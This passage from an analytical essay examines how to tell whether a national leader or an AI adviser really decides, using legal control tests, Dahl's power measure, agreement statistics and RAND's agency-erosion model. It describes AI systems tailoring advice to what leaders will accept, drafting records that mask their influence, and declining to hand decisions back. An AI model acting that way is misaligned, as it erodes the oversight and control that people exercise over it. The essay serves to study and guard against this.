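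Okumura held the title but said the decisions were not his, while Diella received a title with no legal power. Neither arrangement settles who has real authority. If Albanian officials gave every contract to the bidder Diella ranked first, the software would in effect be choosing the winners, whatever the decree said. If they ignored its rankings, its role would be only symbolic.

### Signatures, clicks and public appearances

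A signature shows that the signer, or someone able to reproduce their signature, adopted a text, but not whether the signer considered any alternative. Heads of government routinely sign documents that other people wrote and that they have only skimmed or not read at all. US presidents have also used an autopen, a machine that reproduces their signature.

An approval click is weaker evidence of who acted, since it shows only that somebody pressed a button while logged in to the leader's account. But software can record when the document was opened and when it was approved, and these times are more useful for disproving a claim that the leader exercised judgement than for supporting one. A president who approves a forty-page strike plan nine seconds after opening it has not read it on that screen. If the approval comes after forty minutes, the president may have studied the plan carefully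 or left it open while doing something else.

A public appearance shows that the leader is alive and, if he takes unscripted questions, that he is alert and knows the policy well enough to defend it. A broadcast proves less than a meeting in person, because software can fake video. Neither shows where his arguments came from. President Lee could have explained his legal case for summoning the agency chiefs equally well whether he had held the view since January or learnt it from Gemini that morning. A poor performance proves little either, because many leaders who make their own decisions explain them badly.

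### Launch codes and duress codes

Authentication codes establish a narrower fact with more certainty, namely that the sender of an order had the leader's credentials. In every known system of nuclear command, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025), the national leader decides and a human chain of command carries the order to the people who launch the weapons. The chain should deliver a properly authorised order and prevent a launch without one. If the leader guards the credentials properly, officers who receive an order with a valid code can conclude that it came from the leader, but the code doesn't show why the leader gave it.

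If officers also stopped to examine the president's reasoning, they might fail to respond to a real attack, and each of them would gain a veto that voters never gave them. States therefore have good reason to keep the check narrow. An AI system that takes orders is in a similar position to the officers, except that it may not be able to call a colleague.

Some alarm systems accept a duress code, which appears to work normally but silently warns someone that the user is acting under threat. A state could give its leader a duress code for launch orders. This would help a coerced leader because she knows that she does not want to give the order, and she wants someone else to know it too. She could use the code to alert them while appearing to comply.

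A persuaded leader wants to give the order. If an AI system has convinced him that an attack is coming, he will enter the ordinary code in good faith, and entering the duress code would seem to him like lying. A leader who no longer forms her own views would not use the duress code either, since she has no suppressed wish to reveal. The method depends on the user recognising that someone else is in control, and a leader under an AI system's direction may not recognise it. Another person might, which is one reason lawyers concerned about undue influence interview a client in private.

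### Lin's automated warning chain

A required approval step shows that nothing happened until a human agreed. Several nuclear states have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Lin describes an arrangement that would technically keep such a promise while giving little reassurance. Software processes and interprets satellite and radar data, then sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation with no human involved before it reaches him. The leader is in the loop, but all his information comes from the system. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, would make him more likely to accept the recommendation.

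In November 1979, somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer and caused a false alarm. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin concludes that an AI system responsible for combining those data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Recognising the mistake required looking beyond the sensor data, which the leader in Lin's example can't do.

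Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. In a million days it would raise about one true alarm and ten false ones, so when the recommendation arrives, the chance that the attack is real is only about one in eleven.

If a second warning system had the same error rate as the first, but its errors were independent, and both raised the alarm on the same day, the odds in favour of a real attack would be about 10,000 to one. But if both systems took their data from the same tape, they would make the same mistake, and the chance of a real attack would still be one in eleven. The leader could not tell which situation he was in from the words "high confidence" on his screen.

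The president has the right to refuse, but he lacks a usable refusal, meaning the time, knowledge and alternatives to exercise that right. States could partly fix this by putting people earlier in the chain who can question a radar station directly, and by giving him more time. Whether he can refuse may also depend on where his country keeps its weapons. Lin points out that missiles in fixed silos create pressure to launch on warning, before an attacker can destroy them, and that a state without such missiles would have less to fear from a false alarm.

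Promises to keep a human in the loop do not rule out the chain Lin describes. He notes that "the loop" clearly includes the decision to launch but may not include assessing early warnings or recommending targets. A state could automate both and still truthfully say that a human decides.

### Required and corrective involvement

*Human in the loop* is a loose phrase. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing its spatial picture with a causal one, based on what would happen if the human did nothing. If the process could not produce a decision without her, her involvement is required and she acts as a gate. They reserve "human in the loop" for this case. If the process would carry on and she could only stop, alter or override it, her involvement is corrective and she acts as a switch, which they call "human on the loop".

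Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between two arrangements that an older scale of automation places next to each other, as if they differed only slightly. In the first, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. In the second, it goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time. If a president fell asleep at his desk, a system that needed his approval to start a war would do nothing, but one that gave him ten minutes to object would start it.

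Someone who must approve every decision but approves them all without thinking provides no oversight. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A well-prepared person who can intervene may therefore give better protection than an inattentive one who must approve every decision. Records of interventions can't always distinguish the two, because an overseer who watches closely and rightly leaves a good system alone has the same empty record as one who was absent.

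Someone with a switch can also limit in advance what the system may do. A president could not examine each strike at the pace claimed for US targeting in the war with Iran, but he could still forbid certain kinds of target.

Baum and Laux treat the origin of the human's judgement as a separate matter from her causal position. Their test is whether she could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means. They give these examples:

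- A judge receives a computer's estimate of the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. He weighs it together with the law and his own impression of the case, so his judgement is still separate from the software's.
- A surgeon operates with a display that projects the hidden edges of tissue into her field of view. Her approval is required too, but she could not form the same judgement without the display.
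- A doctor supervises an alarm system in intensive care and can override it. After long use, its predictions have shaped her sense of which patients are in danger, and she relies on that sense even when she overrules it.

The example of the doctor matters most for a verifier, because a president who seems independent when he sometimes rejects his system's recommendations may still be relying on that system for his picture of the world. Baum and Laux add that independent judgement differs from judgement formed through a system only in degree, and that researchers should measure the difference through experiments.

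A head of government often approves particular actions and is also supposed to supervise the system that proposes them. Baum and Laux warn that someone who takes part in a process may lose the distance needed to judge it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the system to show the human where his judgement differs from independent benchmarks. They don't claim that either measure removes the conflict between the two roles.

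### Shadow directors and the exception for advice

Company law has dealt for more than a century with people who run a business from behind its official board. Witney traces the present British definition to an Act of 1917. Under section 251 of the Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is a person whose directions or instructions the company's directors are accustomed to follow. "Accustomed" implies a pattern of conduct, so one obeyed instruction is not enough.

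Judges have disagreed about how submissive the board must be. The government sought to disqualify two men, John Deverell and Peter Hopkins, from managing companies. According to Vistra's *The Deverell case*, the trial judge looked for a board that did as it was told and exercised no substantial judgement of its own. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* (2000), the Court of Appeal asked instead whether the person had real influence over the company's affairs, though not necessarily all of them. The law firm CMS called this test considerably wider, but noted that the influence must still reach the company's core activities.

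In a later case, *Re Mea Corporation*, the court considered who controlled the money of three insolvent companies, not just who was formally a director. According to the judgment, which the National Archives publishes, one of the two men involved, Berry, had never been formally appointed a director of any of the companies. The other, Aviss, appeared in the records as a director of the lead company for nineteen months, but said he hadn't realised it. Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd* explains that the court found both men to be directors or shadow directors because they had controlled how the companies used their trading income and paid their trade creditors.

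A verifier could look at a government in the same way. A system that determined only which ministries received money, and when, would influence nearly everything the government did, even if nobody asked it about foreign policy. The number of people who follow the system also matters. In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004), the judge required that all the directors, or at least a consistent majority, be accustomed to following the alleged shadow director. By analogy, evidence that one minister habitually followed a chatbot would not show that the chatbot directed the cabinet.

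Under section 251, a person does not become a shadow director only because the board acts on advice he gives in a professional capacity. Without this exception, a board that followed its solicitor on every point of law would make him a shadow director. The section makes similar exceptions for instructions given under statutory powers and for guidance from government ministers.

An AI adviser probably does not deserve the same exception. Solicitors have a recognised field and clients can sue them for negligence, and the judges in Deverell's case had in mind advisers who kept to their usual professional practice. A general-purpose chatbot will advise on law, war and the budget. The section applies only to a "person", so the software itself could not be a shadow director. The company that runs the software could be one, but if it sells the same product to millions of customers, a court might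 struggle to find directions addressed to any one of them.

The test is useful because it ignores titles, but it measures only compliance, which can't distinguish a subordinate leader from a well-advised one.

### Two courts look for the real decision-maker

Tax courts examine control more directly. Under a British rule the House of Lords stated in 1906, a company resides where its central management and control "actually abides", which is usually where the board meets. When somebody sets up a foreign board to avoid tax, a court has to find out whether that board decides anything.

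The Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), known as *Wood v Holden*, arose from the sale of a chain of greetings-card shops. The accountants Price Waterhouse devised a scheme for the owners, Ron and Gail Wood. A company in the British Virgin Islands would sell its shares in the business to a Dutch company, Eulalia, which would resell them to the final buyer. The scheme worked only if Eulalia was not resident in Britain. Eulalia's sole managing director was a trust company belonging to the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Price Waterhouse drafted the purchase agreement, which set the price at £23.7 million, and the bank's representatives signed it in July 1996. In October, they approved the resale for about £30.8 million.

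The tax tribunal found no sign that the bank had examined the price. The bank had no analysis on file and had apparently not studied the accounts or the guarantees that Eulalia gave the buyer. The tribunal concluded that signing papers is not the same as deciding, and that an effective decision requires at least some information.

The High Court and then the Court of Appeal disagreed. They distinguished outsiders who propose, advise and influence from those who dictate, and found no evidence that Price Waterhouse had dictated anything. They reasoned that the bank's representatives must have decided to sign, because they had signed. Lord Justice Chadwick thought it inherently improbable that a major bank would let a client's advisers dictate its actions, and added that a poorly informed decision is still a decision. Sir Christopher Staughton observed that the trust company had the right and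 the power to refuse. The High Court judge had allowed one exception, for directors who sign documents "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are".

The burden of proof also affected the outcome. The Woods had to show that the tax assessment was wrong, but once they had produced the bank's resolutions, statements and correspondence, the judges held that the tax authority had to answer with its own evidence. The authority had no evidence that pointed to control from Britain. In a dispute over a president's independence, much would similarly depend on whether he had to prove it or his critics had to disprove it.

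The House of Lords refused to hear a further appeal, as reported in Accountancy Age's *Taxman hit by Dutch residency blow*. Murray, in *Degree of Influence*, argued that the case was wrongly decided, and a commentator on TaxationWeb asked whether the decision had implicitly overturned the wider test in Deverell's case.

Ten years later, the High Court of Australia reached the opposite result on different facts in *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016). Vanda Gould, an accountant in Sydney, controlled four foreign companies that traded in Australian shares. Peter Borgas, who sold corporate services from the Swiss town of Neuchâtel, was a director of three of them. He swore that he made all the commercial decisions there. The trial judge found that his evidence was untruthful, the supporting documents were contrived, and nothing happened in Neuchâtel "but the generation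 of pieces of paper".

The minutes supported this finding. Two of the three companies rarely held more than one directors' meeting a year apart from their annual general meetings, and their minutes recorded only formal business, such as adopting the accounts. The third had no minutes. The directors of the fourth company, a so-called bank in Samoa, knew nothing about its depositors or borrowers and took no interest in whether its loans were risky. They carried out Gould's instructions every time.

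The companies' lawyers argued that a board makes its decisions where it meets, even if it only rubber-stamps an outsider's choices. They warned that any inquiry into what directors were thinking would create uncertainty and encourage litigation. The High Court called these fears exaggerated, since courts regularly judge whether directors have done their duty. It saw no difference between a board that never meets and one that meets only to pretend to decide. The judges doubted that *Wood v Holden* meant such a pretence was enough, but said courts should not follow it if it did.

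The High Court relied on an earlier Australian case, *Esquire Nominees*, to separate influence from control. In that case, the directors of a company on Norfolk Island had followed their accountants' advice in every detail, but the judge found that they would have refused to do anything they considered improper or inadvisable. They had therefore kept control, even though they never refused. They would have given it up if they had been willing to follow any instruction, even one they thought might be unlawful.

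Whether the person signing had the information needed to decide can also settle who was in control. In a later British case, Mr Bock resigned as a company's director but went on making its decisions, while his successor, Mr Trapman, signed documents when told to. The Upper Tribunal held that Bock still controlled the company, and noted the lack of evidence that Trapman had the information needed to make any of the decisions.

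These cases apply only partly to AI advisers. ABN AMRO's right to refuse was credible because it had staff, lawyers and a reputation to protect, and could have turned the Woods away without losing much. A president who has dismissed his experts has the same formal right but much less to support it. Yet under *Wood v Holden* he would still count as the one deciding, as long as he thought about what he was signing.

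The kind of evidence that exposed Gould's directors, their ignorance and thin minutes, would also be harder to find if an AI system were directing a president. The system could brief the president thoroughly on every decision and draft minutes of a long and searching discussion. The president would then know more about the policy than Borgas knew about the share trading, but all of that knowledge would come from the AI system. Anyone who relies on written records therefore has to check whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

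A leader persuaded by an AI system passes both courts' tests. He considers each recommendation, believes it serves the country, and would refuse one he thought improper. But he may never find one improper, because the system also supplies the facts he uses to judge them.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation might try to escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Baum and Laux argue that the wording encourages this, because the rule depends only on whether a human was present. They prefer Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that humans be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

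In the SCHUFA case, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2023, the human and the computer were in different organisations. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

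Baum and Laux note that the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The main evidence was a report from the referring German court that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. An applicant could not get an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score was made, or from SCHUFA, which would not count as having decided anything.

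The ruling has little direct application to heads of government. The GDPR protects individuals whose personal data is processed and does not cover national security, so nobody could use it to challenge a raid on a foreign capital. But the ruling's reasoning applies more widely. If an interior ministry refused nearly every asylum seeker whom a system scored as a risk, the same reasoning would treat the scoring as the decision, regardless of who signed the letters.

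For a verifier, however, the test has the same weakness as the one for shadow directors. The court did not need to find that the bank was unable to refuse, because the applicant deserved an explanation either way.

### Three prime ministers before the courts

Of the two prime ministers who accepted all 400 recommendations, one kept separate advisers and the other did not. Suppose that both read the system's reasoning and agree with it, and that a third signs everything without reading. If courts treated the system as a person who could give instructions, and ignored the exception for professional advice, the four tests would probably classify them as follows:

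| Test | Signs unread | Agrees, with no other source | Agrees, with separate advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow director | The system directs her | The system directs her | The system may direct her |
| *Wood v Holden* | The system controls | She decides | She decides |
| *Bywater* | The system controls | She decides, if she would refuse what she thought improper | She decides |
| *SCHUFA* | The system's output is the decision | The system's output is the decision | The system's output may be the decision |

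All four tests identify the prime minister who signs without reading. None reliably distinguishes between the other two, although of those two only the one with no other source is subordinate. *Bywater* comes closest because its test depends on what she would do with a bad recommendation. A court could sharpen that test by asking whether she has any way to tell that a recommendation is bad.

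## Testing whose judgement prevails when leader and AI disagree

The tax judges asked what a director would have done with a bad recommendation, and usually had to guess. Political scientists in the 1950s had a similar problem when they tried to find out whether bankers, old families or party bosses secretly ran American communities, as many Americans believed. Robert Dahl proposed looking for decisions on which the supposed rulers and other people wanted different things.

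### Dahl's measure of power

Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), started from the intuitive idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They comply, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who turns traffic off its usual route does have power over the drivers. By this definition, a chatbot that recommends what a president was already about to do is not exercising power over the president.

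Dahl quantified this idea by defining A's power over B as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B acts in a certain way if A intervenes, and p₂ is the probability that B acts that way if A does not. In his example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. Asking him politely leaves the chance at 1%, so M is zero. Threatening to fail him raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98. M can be negative, as with a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn.

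In the Venezuelan case, p₁ would be the chance that Trump ordered Maduro's capture after Grok's encouraging reply, and p₂ the chance that he ordered it without the reply. If both were 90%, Grok had no power over the decision. If the reply raised the chance from 50% to 90%, M, the difference between them, was 0.4. But Trump received one reply and made one decision, so nobody can observe both probabilities. Dahl accepted that his formal definition assumed observations that researchers often can't make.

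Dahl also gave two conditions that are easier to check. A and B must have some connection, and A's attempt must come before B's response. If a company president announces policies and his officials obey at once, he seems to be in charge until somebody discovers that the head of sales proposed each one to him first. Dahl thought that a record of when each Soviet leader revealed his position on each issue would show a great deal about who was running the country. The January date of President Lee's position counts in his favour for the same reason.

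Someone must act before a decision is made to have power over it, but acting first doesn't prove that power. Dahl's example leaves out how many of the sales head's proposals the president rejected. If the president adopted five out of fifty, he was choosing among them.

A verifier also cannot tell from M whether a leader is subordinate. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, so a leader who changes her decision after hearing a sound argument raises M as much as one who obeys without thinking. Every useful adviser has some power in this sense.

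### Counting the disagreements

Dahl observed in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that people can state the claim that "they" run things in a form that is almost impossible to disprove. If the visible leaders turn out not to be a ruling elite, a believer can say that a covert group stands behind them, and then that another stands behind that one. Accusations of AI control can take the same form. If the logs show that a president rejected Grok's advice, his critics can say that a different model, or an aide who had consulted one, was directing him.

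Dahl's test for a ruling elite was to examine decisions on which preferences differed and see whether the supposed rulers regularly got their way. He complained that C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter, who both believed in such elites, had never examined "an array of specific cases". G. William Domhoff, who quotes the remark, replies that Dahl had turned an argument about substance into one about method. Domhoff has a point, because anyone who looks only at open disagreements will miss control of the agenda, which can keep an option from ever reaching the leader. But the test requires an accuser to name a system and a set of decisions, and to accept that the evidence might clear the leader.

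To apply the test to a leader and an adviser system, a verifier needs the leader's prior judgement, which is her own view, recorded before she sees the system's recommendation. Without it, the verifier can calculate only the agreement rate, the share of her final decisions that match the system's recommendations.

Suppose a leader makes 200 decisions and 190 match the system's recommendation, an agreement rate of 95%. Two very different histories could produce that rate. In both, whenever the leader already agreed with the system, the decision matched its recommendation.

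| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 200 | 200 |
| Prior judgement matched the recommendation | 188 | 120 |
| Prior judgement differed | 12 | 80 |
| Leader's prior judgement prevailed | 10 | 10 |
| System's recommendation prevailed | 2 | 70 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Share of disagreements the leader won | 83% | 12.5% |

The agreement rate depends only on how many decisions went against the system, which was ten in both histories. If ten of 200 decisions went against the system, the leader and the system could have disagreed on anywhere from 10 to all 200, so the leader could have prevailed in anywhere from 5% to 100% of their disagreements.

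Even a dozen disagreements can be informative. If each one is an independent trial, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of winning runs from about 55% to 95% for the first leader and from about 7% to 22% for the second, so the ranges don't overlap.

A single percentage can still mislead, because some decisions matter far more than others. If the first leader won ten disagreements about the wording of speeches and lost two about going to war, her score of 83% would overstate her control. Dahl had the same problem comparing his own power to make ten students sit an exam with the New Haven police's power to stop about half the drivers near his office from parking too long. He concluded that no valid method could combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale. A verifier should therefore report the results for wars, budgets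 and appointments separately.

### Why different causes leave the same record

Prior judgements are rare, and an outsider will usually have at most a list of recommendations and decisions. Such a list cannot show who was in control, for the following reasons:

1. The list gives the system's recommendation and the leader's decision on each question, and nothing else.
2. If the leader studies a question herself and independently reaches the system's conclusion, the two entries match.
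3. If she defers to the system, they also match.
4. If the system predicts what she will accept and recommends only that, they match again.
5. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely to appear under that explanation.
6. A long run of matches can be equally likely under all three.

It follows that a long run of matches does not by itself reveal whether the leader concurred, deferred or was anticipated.

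Step 4 draws on what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called "anticipated reactions". Powerful people often do not need to give orders, because others guess what they would punish or reject and act accordingly. *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* describes a theory in which voters have this kind of indirect influence. Elected officials keep the public's real or imagined preferences in mind, so citizens affect policy without proposing anything. The article finds this influence ambiguous, because leaders also help form the opinions they respond to.

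If a president's decisions match his AI system's advice 200 times, the system may be determining his decisions, or it may have learnt to predict what he wants, in which case his preferences are shaping its advice. The second can happen without any plan on the system's part. If he has complained about sanctions in earlier conversations, and the model receives those conversations along with his next question, its reply may simply fit his complaints.

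A leader and an AI system can also share control over a decision. Suppose that a prime minister would choose to spend 2.2% of national income on defence but would accept anything between 2% and 3%. A system that is biased towards high spending and can predict her limits recommends 3%. She signs, and the list shows that her decision matched the recommendation. Her limits ruled out 4%, but the system determined the figure within them. The narrower her limits, the more she controls, but the list doesn't record them.

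Step 6 is the easiest to challenge. People who think for themselves often disagree, so a very high agreement rate looks suspicious, and reasonably so if the verifier has something to compare it with. Suppose a panel of former ministers answers the same 200 questions without seeing the system's recommendations and agrees with it 70% of the time. If the leader judged as they do, she would match the system on about 140 questions and would almost never reach 190 by chance. If she matched it on 190, the verifier could all but rule out that she was judging independently in the way the panel does. But she might share the system's priorities more closely than the panel does, or the system might be tailoring its recommendations to her. The comparison narrows the possibilities, but it relies on the panel's answers, which are not in the list.

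The ten decisions that went against the system don't settle the question either. An independent leader rejects recommendations she disagrees with, but a deferential leader who knows somebody is counting might reject a few unimportant ones for show. Rejections can also happen because a system that recommends what it predicts the leader will choose is sometimes wrong. The reasons she gave for each refusal would be better evidence than the number of refusals.

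A leader's genuine prior judgement distinguishes agreement from deference, because it shows what she thought before the system could influence her on that question. It cannot show whether the system fitted its recommendation to the views it predicted she would hold. To check that, a verifier would have to find out what the system would have recommended to a leader with different views.

### When a leader changes her mind

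Dahl's test counts every change of mind as a defeat. That seems unfair to the leader in the second history, who gave up her own view 70 times. Perhaps she was sensible to listen, because the system had identified a treaty clause or a flaw in a forecast that she had missed. The first leader, who held out in ten of twelve disagreements, may just have been stubborn. People consult advisers to learn from them, and a test that penalises learning would reward leaders for ignoring good advice.

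The objection is right that the count cannot prove subordination, because a leader with good sense might also lose most disagreements with the AI. A verifier therefore needs evidence about how the leader changed her mind.

One useful comparison is between her responses to good and bad recommendations. Suppose that outside experts review the 80 disagreements and judge that the system was right in 70 and wrong in 10. Two leaders could each have given way 70 times:

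| | Gave way when the system was right | Gave way when the system was wrong | Disagreements won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who discriminates | 68 of 70 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 80 |
| Leader who does not | 61 of 70 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 80 |

Dahl's test gives both leaders the same score. But the leader in the top row nearly always gives way to sound recommendations and rarely to unsound ones, so something besides the system's recommendation is affecting her decisions. The other leader gives way about nine times in ten, whether the advice is sound or not. Like Raz's case for deferring to a good adviser, this comparison works only in fields where somebody can tell good advice from bad.

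The verifier can also ask the leader what changed her mind. If a reason persuaded her, she should be able to state it, say what facts would have defeated it, and apply it to a later case, including one where it counts against the AI system. This is more demanding than asking whether she agreed, but a leader who can explain the system's reasons may still be under its direction. The fictional oversight committee in AI 2027, for example, could probably have repeated very well the explanations that made it drop its objections.

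It therefore matters whether she could have confirmed the reason without the system. A government lawyer can look up a treaty clause, but the leader may have nothing to compare with the system's own forecast of how a foreign crowd would react. If she changes her mind 70 times for reasons that her own officials have checked, she has learnt from an adviser. But if the system supplied both the reasons and the facts behind them, the same record is some evidence of subordination, even if every argument was correct.

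### The four parts of a usable refusal

Dahl's test gives no result when leader and system never disagree. The prime minister who keeps separate advisers, but has still accepted all 400 recommendations, may never have disagreed with the system. *Studying Power*, from Who Rules America?, quotes the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the chance of people realising their own will even against resistance. Under that definition, a verifier can still ask whether the prime minister would have a chance of prevailing if the two did disagree.

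To refuse in practice, a leader needs the time, knowledge and alternatives that the leader in Lin's warning chain lacked, and must be able to bear the consequences. The refusal must also take effect. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who disputes a diagnosis made by software. The doctor must be able to change the diagnosis without the software overriding the change, and the hospital must then act on the changed version.

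The leader needs enough time before the deadline to understand the AI's recommendation and look into her doubts. Ten minutes may be enough for an appointment she has considered for weeks, but not for a strike plan she has never seen. A verifier can compare the time she had with the time her officials normally take to examine a similar proposal. If she usually gets recommendations an hour before she must act, and her officials need a day to examine them, she has a formal right to refuse but usually too little time to judge whether she should.

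A leader can competently reject an AI system's recommendation without matching the system's expertise. She has to recognise which assumptions the recommendation depends on, and she or her staff must be able to say what the government would do instead. A finance minister who rejects a bank rescue plan on Sunday night still needs another plan before the markets open on Monday.

A leader's alternative source of advice has to be separate from the AI system. Economists don't qualify if they draft their briefings with the same model or take their figures from the same database. Separate staff also need access to the leader. An intelligence service that disagrees with the system gives her no alternative if an office summarises its reports with the same software before she sees them.

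Formal rules are most likely to hide the penalty for rejecting an AI system's advice. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, says that a team should be able to move work back from an AI agent to a human "without friction or stigma". It warns that organisations under pressure to produce more will keep delegating more. In government, the stigma may come from how people assign blame. A president who follows a respected system and gets a bad result can point to the recommendation, but if he overrules it and the result is equally bad, he looks reckless. He will therefore tend to follow the system even when he thinks it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

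Rules can also make it harder to reject an AI's recommendation. A ministry might let officials accept a recommendation with one click but require a long written defence for rejecting it. Requiring some explanation may be worthwhile, because a leader who must give reasons is less likely to refuse on a whim. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) warns against needless paperwork and opaque appeals, which most burden the people with the least time and power. It says accountable delegation requires usable reasons, the ability to object and obtain a remedy, and a way to fall back when dependence becomes dangerous.

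A leader needs all four parts at once, because a week to decide is of little use with nobody to ask, and even a good team of diplomats can't help if the deadline passes before they finish reading.

A verifier can examine these parts without waiting for a disagreement by checking calendars, staff lists, budgets and the rules for overriding a recommendation. This evidence is strongest when it shows that something is missing. For example, a staff list can show that a minister had no economists in her ministry to consult, but if there are some, the verifier still has to find out whether she listens to them.

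### RAND's model of eroding agency

A leader can be able to refuse an AI system's advice in practice this year and lose that ability over the next five years without deciding to give it up. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure this kind of loss in groups. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine individual preferences into a decision.

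The central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose members get what they want whenever they all want the same thing, even if everyone else objects. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

A cabinet of five ministers who decide by majority can illustrate the three ways in which AI is thought to reduce human agency. Any three ministers form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human.

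- In *disenfranchisement*, fewer humans have a part in the decision. If the government abolishes two of the five seats, any two of the remaining three ministers can decide, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three.
- In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the group that decides. If the cabinet keeps its five ministers and gives votes to two systems, a majority is four out of seven. There are now 35 minimal coalitions, of which only five are entirely human. The two systems together need just two ministers to win.
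- In *agenda control*, AI systems affect which options reach the ministers, so the ministers' votes may count as much as before while their choices narrow.

Moon and Boudreaux identify a terminal state of this process in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A country with a human dictator would have the same mathematical form, so a verifier has to check who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

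The model gives a precise meaning to the worry that humans are losing control bit by bit, and it could show the loss accelerating. It is less useful for judging a single leader, because someone must first establish which coalitions are decisive in practice. If no policy can pass without the president's signature, he belongs to every decisive coalition on paper, but he may sign whatever an AI system recommends. To find out, an analyst would need to know what happens when he and the system disagree, which is the evidence that Dahl's test requires.

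In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggested tracking simpler trends: how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a system's authority covers. The number of overrides was ten in both of the two histories, so it doesn't distinguish them. It will also fall if the system improves. Time and scope are more informative, because a leader who has less time each year to judge a wider range of recommendations is losing the practical ability to refuse them, however many she overrides.

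Boudreaux also said that he sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, in effect recording a prior judgement, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

Boudreaux said that each decision to delegate might make perfect sense, and that the danger comes from thousands of them adding up. Neither RAND publication claims that delegation is usually foolish. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) explains how this danger can build up by distinguishing a person's abilities, her dependence on AI, and how much work she hands over, each of which affects the others over time.

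Suppose a ministry's staff make the right decision 80 times in 100 and an AI system does so 85 times. The minister sensibly hands the work to the system. After two years without practice, the staff are right 75 times in 100, and an improved system is right 90 times. The gap has grown from 5 to 15, so the case for delegating looks three times as strong, partly because the ministry delegated. The paper also describes the opposite effect, where delegation can free people to learn something more valuable, such as how to supervise the system, and so increase their expertise.

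### Whether an institution can take decisions back

RAND's interview gives three reasons why humans might be unable to take back control from AI systems: the systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills, and removing the systems from many connected institutions would be costly and complicated. In 2026, people disagreed about whether these obstacles would be decisive.

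Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not permanently disempower humans, who may keep effective decision rights, other systems or people to turn to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who claims that disempowerment is permanent therefore has to explain how each of these safeguards would fail. That is a fair demand, and a verifier can inspect each safeguard.

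*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests another reason for hope, which is that AI systems in charge of important decisions might return them voluntarily. They might conclude that the transfer had been a mistake, that they had finished the limited job they were given, or that they couldn't continue without becoming more capable than they could safely be. They might also discover that their own values were faulty and be honest enough to step aside. The essay argues that this is likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle human decision-making institutions in the meantime.

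One reader replied that keeping the institutions was necessary but probably not sufficient, because they could formally continue to exist after losing the competence to take over again. Reviewing a proposal exercises judgement about someone else's solution, but it gives no practice in thinking of the options, choosing under pressure and carrying the choice through. The reader added that organisations first delegate the most expensive decisions, which are the ones that taught people to judge. A minister's comments on the system's proposals might sound competent long after she had lost the ability to produce an equivalent plan, and nothing would expose the loss if the system performed well.

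Older work on automation supports this reply. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves people responsible for emergencies while depriving them of the practice needed to handle them. *AI Debris* (2026), which draws on Bainbridge, argues that organisations that remove an AI system may be short of skilled staff and their unwritten knowledge, and less confident in human decisions, even though they often expect human abilities to return.

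The voluntary return of decisions would also give a verifier little reassurance, because the AI systems, or the companies that run them, could still choose not to return them, like Pettit's doorkeeper, who can close the door at will. To be usable, a leader's refusal has to work even when the system tries to continue.

Some writers would avoid the problem by limiting what people hand over to AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes relying on AI systems to manage the risks of powerful AI, while humans keep their options open and retain control of long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth. But people who have stopped making difficult short-term decisions may be less prepared to make the long-term ones, particularly if AI also provides the facts.

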